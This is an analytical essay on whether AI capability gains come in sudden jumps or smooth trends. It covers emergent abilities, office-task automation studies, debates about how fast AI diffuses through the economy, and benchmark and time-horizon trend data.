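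| Computing power | Loss per digit | Each digit right (p) | Whole answer right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 77.9% |

The loss halved twice over the first three models, so anyone recording it could have extended the pattern by one more halving and predicted the 13.5%. An observer who saw only the models' scores on a test of 100 questions, about zero, zero and two right answers, might have concluded that they couldn't do the task at all.

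Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. They warned that scoring only exact answers can make many small improvements look like a leap. On six of the tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss was already falling in small models whose scores had not changed. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because several of their examples were multiple-choice or classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong. The falling loss also did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

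There are other ways to produce a false jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a pass mark makes any smoothly rising score look like a sudden jump. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also make a threshold appear that neither group shows alone. The work recommends repeating the measurement with a continuous score, with questions sorted by difficulty and with differently worded prompts, and looking for changes inside the model before the visible jump. If a jump passes all these checks, the case that it is real is much stronger.

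### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some jumps remain even when performance is scored continuously. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested models saved at different points in training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. If the probability a model gives to the right option out of four rises from 24% to 28%, and the other three share the rest equally, its answer flips from wrong to right. Du and colleagues therefore also measured that probability, along with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. In the example, the Brier score only improves from 0.77 to 0.69. Yet all three measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

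They proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. An ability would be emergent if models with a loss above some threshold lack it and models with a loss below that threshold have it. Because loss falls predictably, a jump is easier to anticipate once researchers know the threshold. Even then, loss can be a poor guide. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities when the data changed.

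Models face a hard limit on some tasks. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of processing layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Measuring performance differently cannot remove that threshold, but a different method can get around some of these limits. A model that writes down intermediate steps goes through its layers again for each new token, so it doesn't have to do all the work in one pass. Writing out steps also let the 40-million-parameter LaMDA in the table add 8-digit numbers, while the far larger GPT-3 models struggled with shorter ones.

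Averages can also hide real jumps. According to the survey, models of the same size that start training from different random values sometimes fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. If one in ten models gains the ability at a small size, five in ten at a medium size and nine in ten at a large size, the average rises smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A laboratory that can afford only one training run at the largest size would probably see a jump, but couldn't be sure of it beforehand.

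Recent work has mostly stopped looking for one explanation that covers every case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the Stanford explanation, in which scores for exact answers jump while the probabilities of single tokens follow a smooth power law. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another proposal, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions. If so, many jumps that seem separate would be side effects of these two gradual improvements.

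Prediction remains the weak point of the smooth view. Researchers can predict a score when they know in advance which underlying quantity to follow and how it determines the score, as in the ten-digit example. They know neither of these things for a skill that nobody has thought to test. The survey finds that extrapolating from smaller models still gives little warning of emergent abilities.

The right measure also depends on the purpose. Nine correct digits out of ten are good evidence that a model is learning arithmetic, but a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit won't reach the intended account. The last column of the table is the relevant measure for users who need the whole answer and can't correct it, and they experience a real leap. A partly correct answer already saves time for someone who can check and correct it, so the model becomes useful to them earlier and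 more gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore explain well why many leaps should have been foreseeable, but those leaps are just as large for people who depend on complete answers.

### Rising tides in office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech looked for sudden gains across ordinary jobs. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, wrote one or two concrete examples of each, and collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher. Half the answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were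 better.

The study's title refers to two ways in which automation could spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then moves on to longer ones. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on short and long tasks together. To tell the two apart, Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀T)))

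where T is the time the task takes a person, and the slope b shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. They found a = 1.02 and b = −0.27, which fits their average success rate if T is in minutes. At a success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in length costs only 6.6 percentage points. When they applied the same formula to METR's original data on time horizons, they got a slope four times as steep, −1.08. The table compares the two slopes, with the steeper curve set to match the other at one hour.

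| Time the task takes a person | MIT slope (−0.27) | METR slope (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

If models improve until they do as well on any task as they used to do on one a tenth as long, each task takes the success rate in the row above it. Success on 10-hour tasks then rises from 57% to 63% on the MIT slope, and from 37% to 63% on METR's.

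Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could do doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is so short largely because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. If success fell as steeply as METR found, the same yearly rise would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

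The flat slope may partly come from how Mertens and colleagues built the tasks. Each example was a text of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. Real work that takes ten hours often includes finding documents, using software and talking to colleagues. If the prompt already supplies the results of that work, the model's part of a long task may be hardly more difficult than its part of a short one. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out such work. They think the 700-word limit, if it had any effect, would have made long tasks look harder.

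AI models also screened the tasks. GPT-4 first selected the 63% of catalogue tasks for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote the examples and checked that a language model could complete them. The 60% success rate therefore applies to tasks already selected as suitable for AI, and the screening may have removed long tasks that models would have failed.

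The workers also estimated the durations, in nearly all cases after reading the models' answers. Random errors in those estimates make a slope look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, an error they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still explain part of it. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, since METR's research and programming tasks mostly have definite right answers and many office tasks don't.

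More fundamentally, a smooth average can consist of many sudden changes. If one of 100 tasks went from certain failure to certain success each month, the average success rate would rise by a steady one percentage point a month, but the person who does each task for a living would see AI master it suddenly. Only five of the 41 models attempted any given example, so the study can't follow single tasks through successive generations of AI. Its evidence against sudden change is good for large groups of tasks, including most of the job families it examined separately, but much weaker for one worker's speciality.

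A flat slope doesn't rule out a jump over time either, because a single new model that raised success by 30 points on short and long tasks alike would leave the slope almost unchanged. The quarterly results are better evidence against a jump, since they lie reasonably close to a straight trend. But they cover only about a year and a half and end with models that newer ones have since replaced.

The age of the models affects some findings more than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model at that date, whereas later models add to abilities that earlier ones have shown. The models Mertens and colleagues tested reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about five minutes, which should no longer be taken as a limit. Their 70% success rate on longer tasks is better read as a minimum for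 what AI can now do on similar work.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down. That holds only if progress doesn't accelerate, and Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration plausible before 2030, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research.

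## Two views on whether a capable AI is close to wide use

Faster progress in AI research may not bring wide use any sooner. Some people expect organisations and individuals to take decades to put powerful AI to work, however quickly laboratories improve it. Others expect AI to also speed up the engineering, manufacturing and paperwork that follow an invention. Both groups accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing fast, so a new benchmark record gives little reason to favour one view over the other.

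### Wide use at its own pace

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They call the development of new methods invention and the development of products innovation. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion follows from many such decisions. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They offer this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

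AI use spreads most slowly where errors can do serious harm. One of the essay's examples is software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says that an AI agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes jobs. A heart pacemaker works unsupervised in a high-stakes setting, but it has a single purpose. A language model that drafts treatment plans is general-purpose and its task is high-stakes, so a doctor has to check the plans.

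Even a flawless AI would face external limits. Clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and a better model does not make patients recover or relapse any sooner. The guide in AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of delaying upgrades are obvious.

Software engineering has few such barriers, which makes it a good test. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes the job as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. Engineers first work out what customers need, then write and debug the code, and finally test it, fit it into other systems and take responsibility for it. AI shortens the middle layer, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. If that third took no time, the same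 team could do only 1.5 times as much. He thinks the outer layers may be growing as the middle one shrinks.

Outside such professions, AI may hardly have touched daily life. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he found it easy not to think about AI during a few weeks off for his wedding in New England. He compares AI to the Industrial Revolution in scale, but says that most people have not received very tangible new goods from AI and that society resists change more now than it did then. He thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

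Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their forecast since 2025 but now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Their original essay barely mentioned it. In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, they conceded that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. He still denies that any milestone in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining barriers are outside the lab. For the same reason, he thinks today's models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of work on reliability, integration and law.

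Their newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), treats the barriers as things to remove. It announces a non-profit laboratory to study what holds back AI's effects, and criticises people who name clinical trials as the obstacle to new medicines and stop there. It says the next step is to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might change. The estimate of "decades" is therefore partly a forecast about politics, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning a government that reformed drug trials quickly would shorten the delay.

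### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The standard precedent for a long delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required a new factory, and an owner whose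 old one still ran well had good reason to wait. Narayanan estimates that the reorganisation took about 40 years.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such a reorganisation can distort economic statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year. It buys a new technology and moves ten of them to redesigning procedures and training colleagues. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are developing a better way of working, which is valuable, but statisticians mostly do not count it. Two years later the redesign is complete, all 100 workers return to production, and output reaches 120. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the real gain since the start is 20%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

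The statistics understate progress in the early years and overstate it afterwards. A country that invests heavily in AI could therefore see weak productivity figures for some time before the benefits appear. But a technology that will never bring benefits produces the same dip, so weak early figures don't indicate whether they will follow. The J-curve also doesn't fix the length of the delay. Replacing buildings took forty years, but reorganising an office around new software might take much less.

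### Speeding up one step or all of them

Suppose a new AI method takes two years to develop and two more to turn into a dependable product. Manufacturers then need three years to supply the hardware, regulators three to approve the product, and organisations five to adopt it. With these invented figures, the sequence takes 15 years.

| What speeds up | Total in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Method, ten times faster | 13.2 |
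| Method, product and production, each ten times faster | 8.7 |
| Every step, twice as fast | 7.5 |

Doubling the speed of every step saves more time than making only the first three steps ten times faster. Even if the method were available instantly, the other steps would still take 13 years. The total also depends on whether steps overlap. If manufacturers and regulators did their work during the same three years, the total would be 12 years, and faster manufacturing alone would save nothing because approval would still take three.

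Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to the 13.2 figure, with a fast start and later steps that take about as long as before. Their opponents expect every step to get shorter, the later ones perhaps by far more than half.

### How AI could shorten the later steps

A software company can change the model behind its product and give every customer the new one on the same day, whereas factory owners had to rebuild to get the full benefit of electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that these were curious early users, and that the next 100 million apparently took a year. But they accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the 1990s, many people waited years for computers and internet connections to become cheap enough to consider using.

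AI can also do some of the work of introducing AI. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to help them use its models in their operations. Much of this work is programming, which AI does well, and AI can also draft manuals, training material and applications to regulators. Once a firm has connected one model to its records and procedures, it can often switch to a better one without redoing all that work. But producing documents faster can create more work for the people who have to handle them. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which means more work for lawyers. Similarly, if companies can write permit applications ten times faster but the permit office still reads them at the old speed, the queue gets longer.

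In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) makes the most direct recent case against fixed bottlenecks. theahura argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. In this view, whatever slows AI down is usually some task that people do, and a developer can pay enough of them to record themselves doing it, then train the next model on the recordings. The same method applies to managing other AIs, and investment in robotics is extending it to physical work. theahura has not yet heard a reason why any particular human task should stay out of AI's reach.

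This argument is strong where the obstacle is a skill the AI lacks, as many obstacles in offices are, but it does not cover all of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. A law that requires a doctor's signature and a trial that follows patients for five years are obstacles even for an AI that has all the necessary skills.

In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, puts more weight on research. He thinks developers might soon build an AI that can develop its own successor, and that the resulting self-improvement "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world". In March 2025, Forethought described how this might happen quickly. Once AI can do all AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of training and running language models was doubling about every six months,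 probably faster than the research effort behind it was growing. If that relation held after AI took over the research, better software would add researchers faster than new ideas became harder to find.

Forethought examined two obstacles. All those researchers would have to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and training each new model could take months. Forethought thinks efficiency gains could ease both. If training efficiency doubled twice, for instance, a four-month training run would take one month on the same chips.

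So far this speeds up only the first of the five steps. The others would benefit if the AI researchers also worked on chips, robots, medicines and better ways to test them. Forethought's estimate leaves out hardware improvements, which would make an explosion more likely, though a factory would still have to make any better chip they designed.

A slow start would not refute any of this. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That argument is sound, because we would learn little about what happens once AI can do the jobs that hold it back from watching it spread slowly for several years while people still did every one of them.

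### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link when no amount of progress on other tasks can make up for doing it slowly or badly. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output Y as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task replaces another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, Y would only equal the output of the remaining one. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), which is the same arithmetic as adding up the years in the five-step example.

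The table takes two tasks that start out equal and lets AI improve one of them.

| Improvement in one task | Gain in total output, σ = 0.5 | Gain in total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, total output can at most double, because the other task has not improved. With σ at 2, the gains have no limit, because the improved task increasingly replaces the other. A cheap video call can replace some business trips in this way, but extra computer programs cannot replace a missing engine part.

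Something similar happens across whole industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that televisions and food are poor substitutes for healthcare and education. As some goods became cheaper to make, the services that are hard to make more efficient took up a growing share of people's incomes and slowed economic growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

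A machine can also remove a weak link by taking over the slow task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task, and firms use whichever costs less. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines have been improving at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. At three points a year, a machine's advantage takes about 23 years to double.

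Jones and Tonetti then estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the ones they already did, about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The finding supports both camps. Better machines at old tasks achieved little because other tasks held output back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and most growth came from extending machines to new tasks, which theahura expects AI to do. The exact figure deserves caution because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic", and assumed from the start that σ is below 1.

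Their projections depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that no weak links remain in the model to slow growth. In both cases, automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation.

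Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly and to be probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. Jones also sees a danger in weak links, because a useful product needs every link to hold but an attacker has to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at programming could therefore do serious harm, for example by helping a criminal hack the financial system, well before it transforms the economy.

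The limits may be looser in research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget that can use people or machines for each task. How much AI speeds up the laboratory depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table applies his formula with a bottleneck strength equivalent to σ = 0.5. It compares the speed of progress with that of a laboratory that uses only people, first for an AI that does 100 times as much per dollar as a person, then for one whose work costs practically nothing.

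| Share of research tasks AI does | AI does 100 times as much per dollar | AI's work is practically free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 84 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | 100 times | No limit |

If AI can do 50% of the work in research, even a free AI of unlimited intelligence makes research only four times faster. At 90%, the remaining tasks are a tenth of the original work, which gives a tenfold gain, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on them, which gives another tenfold gain. The five-step example leaves out the second gain because the freed time and money are not reused. The second gain is also missing when the remaining task is mostly waiting. For example, ten times as many staff cannot find out in six months whether patients survive for five years. Research that runs entirely on computers should therefore come much closer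 to the gains in the table than research on medicines.

In the same model, a small improvement in AI speeds up progress only in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. In a laboratory where that share is 20%, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up progress by about 2%. Benjamin Jones takes his question from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024 urged people to work out which things "become limiting factors when intelligence is very high". So even someone who expects very powerful AI can think in terms of weak links.

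*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) finds much of Charles Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. At 13% the economy doubles in just under six years, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. Both rates are far above anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Both also require AI to do most kinds of work within 14 years, and the formula does not predict whether AI will do so.

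### The facts in dispute

The number of weak links that remain depends on whether gains on some tasks carry over to others. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. theahura expects the gap to close as developers collect training data for one task after another. If the gap closes, the deciding and delivering layers of software engineering would shrink along with the middle one.

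Companies also need to know whether they can use the result without checking it. If a person has to read every answer, the job can go only as fast as that person reads, so a faster model makes little difference. Narayanan reports that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. He hopes it will catch up, which would make automation easier.

For physical work, how soon AI is widely used depends largely on how fast factories can expand. A software update can improve every existing robot overnight, but a warehouse that has none still needs robots to be built. Clark and Forethought have the stronger case where existing computers are enough, and a weaker one where wide use needs new chips, machines or power stations.

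Permission to use AI depends on choices that measurements of AI cannot predict. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people resist driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, so a good safety record evidently does not guarantee acceptance. Legislators might relax the rules as they gain experience with AI, or tighten them if it threatens too many jobs. Narayanan expects a stronger political backlash if people who work in AI simply accept that machines will take over much of their work, and he wants them to set clear limits on what AI does.

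## Whether recent measurements show jumps

The best candidate for a recent jump is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Enough models have come out before and after that date to estimate how big the jump was and how much of the later progress came from a faster pace. Measurements of the newest models are less certain, because these models can already do most of the tasks in the older tests.

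### The arrival of reasoning models

Epoch AI's April 2026 test used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. On WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The researchers scored each of eight curves mainly on how well it predicted the results of models released over the next six months, so a curve that fit old data but had no predictive value would do badly. They then added one data point, refitted the curves and repeated the check. They also ran a version that filled the gaps between record-setting models with straight lines, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

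On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and all others did best. The reasoning models started above the line for the others and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, and adds that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The test is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress than of a sudden break.

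Epoch AI has published the scores behind its ECI graph, up to 1 September 2026. The line through record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year, and the line through record-setting reasoning models rises by 14.

Single releases were much less regular. Claude 3 Opus had gained only 0.3 points on GPT-4 in eleven and a half months, whereas OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the best earlier score was 130.0, from June. By AI Impacts' formula, o1-mini was a jump of about ten months:

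(136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 6.4 − 0.2 = 0.8 years

In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7, which was 7.5 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model at the time. That gap equals about 1.2 years of progress at the old rate.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ranges do not overlap, so it is fairly certain that o1 leads, but the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 19 points, which is seven months to three years of progress at the old rate.

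Even three years is well below the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. At the old rate, a ten-year jump would take 64 points, while the total gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026, is 36 points.

The two lines also separate the jump from the change of pace. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line also rises faster, so the gap had grown to 6.7 points by December, and part of o1's lead was already due to the faster pace. The table compares three explanations with the best score any model had reached by each date. The jump-only column adds 4.7 points once and keeps the old rate. The pace-only column uses 17 points a year, the rate needed to reach the June 2026 score without a jump.

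| Date | Jump only | Change of pace only | Both | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | 139.0 | 137.1 | 141.0 | 142.7 |
| September 2025 | 143.7 | 149.8 | 151.5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | 148.4 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

Assuming a jump with no change of pace gives a figure 14 points too low for June 2026, so the pace must have changed. Assuming only a change of pace fits the last two rows well but misses o1 by more than five points, which is outside o1's range. The evidence for a jump therefore depends on a few models from the first months, and all the later models provide the evidence for a faster pace.

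After o1, releases stayed close to the new rate of 14 points a year. The biggest step relative to that rate was OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which arrived about seven weeks early.

The old rate calls for some caution because it averages an almost flat year with a fast one, in which non-reasoning models gained 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. The faster pace may have begun before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within the same few months. The scores cannot show which of these changes mattered most, because models began to write out their reasoning at about the same time as developers let them use more computing power per answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

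### The length of tasks AI can do

The growth of METR's time horizons has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
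|---|---|---|
| Long run, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in the test. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models' past progress had not changed. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added still longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment.

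A doubling time is calculated from the slope of a line through many models, so it can hide jumps between them. The most striking candidate for a jump is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, a model released ten weeks later should have reached just under 8 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which put it eleven weeks ahead of the trend.

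The measurement is too imprecise to confirm even this small step. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would put the model thirteen months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so few tasks remained to measure the upper limit of its ability. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

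*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that people have timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none of those five took longer than 18.5 hours. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, so a jump among the newest models could come from wrong estimates of how long a few tasks take.

The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain task lengths and for people who had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

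An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the recorded time is right for one-hour tasks, but ordinary experts would need 20 hours for tasks recorded as taking ten. A model that went from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones in a year would have improved twentyfold instead of tenfold, and the doubling time would be 2.8 months instead of 3.6.

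### Forecasts of a slowdown

According to one forecast from early 2026, growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. If reinforcement learning used 1% of a budget, for example, developers could increase it tenfold in one year and almost tenfold again in the next without a larger budget. After that, it would use nearly the whole budget and could grow only as fast as the budget did.

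The forecast slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, about the pace that was forecast to end. The forecast could still prove correct in 2027, and a trend line through many models would be slow to show a change in the last few months.

A pause in releases can easily look like a plateau on the ECI. On 1 September 2026, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for twelve weeks, and the frontier was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's trend line. But that frontier score was still inside the 90% range for the next record-setting model, and by October Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, close to the trend line.

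A plateau is also hard to predict from the curve itself. Suppose time horizons start at one hour and grow along an S-curve. By the time exponential growth would have reached 8 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have reached 7.9 hours, and one with a ceiling of 100 hours would have reached 7.5. METR's usual error is a factor of two, which is too large to distinguish the three curves at that point. This is why METR does not fit an S-curve. Until a slowdown appears in the data, tiny differences in the early measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

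Forecasts of faster growth have had mixed results too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is close to her January forecast, but the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, so the result doesn't show whether that forecast was right.

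The year before, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but none of these investments had produced a very large jump.

### What the scales can and cannot show

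Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing scale can measure the size of an advance in AI. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether ten ECI points, or one doubling of the time horizon, represents the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top. On this view, benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

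This matters a great deal for time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. A slight improvement in a model can raise its horizon from one end of that range to the other. That 15-fold increase is nearly four doublings, which would take more than two years at the long-run rate.

When Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability directly, instead of converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's original curve. METR's simpler method smooths over the flat stretch, so its graph may show ability well but have partly wrong labels in minutes. More accurate labels would add a jump among the 2023 and 2024 models that did not occur in their ability. Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth.

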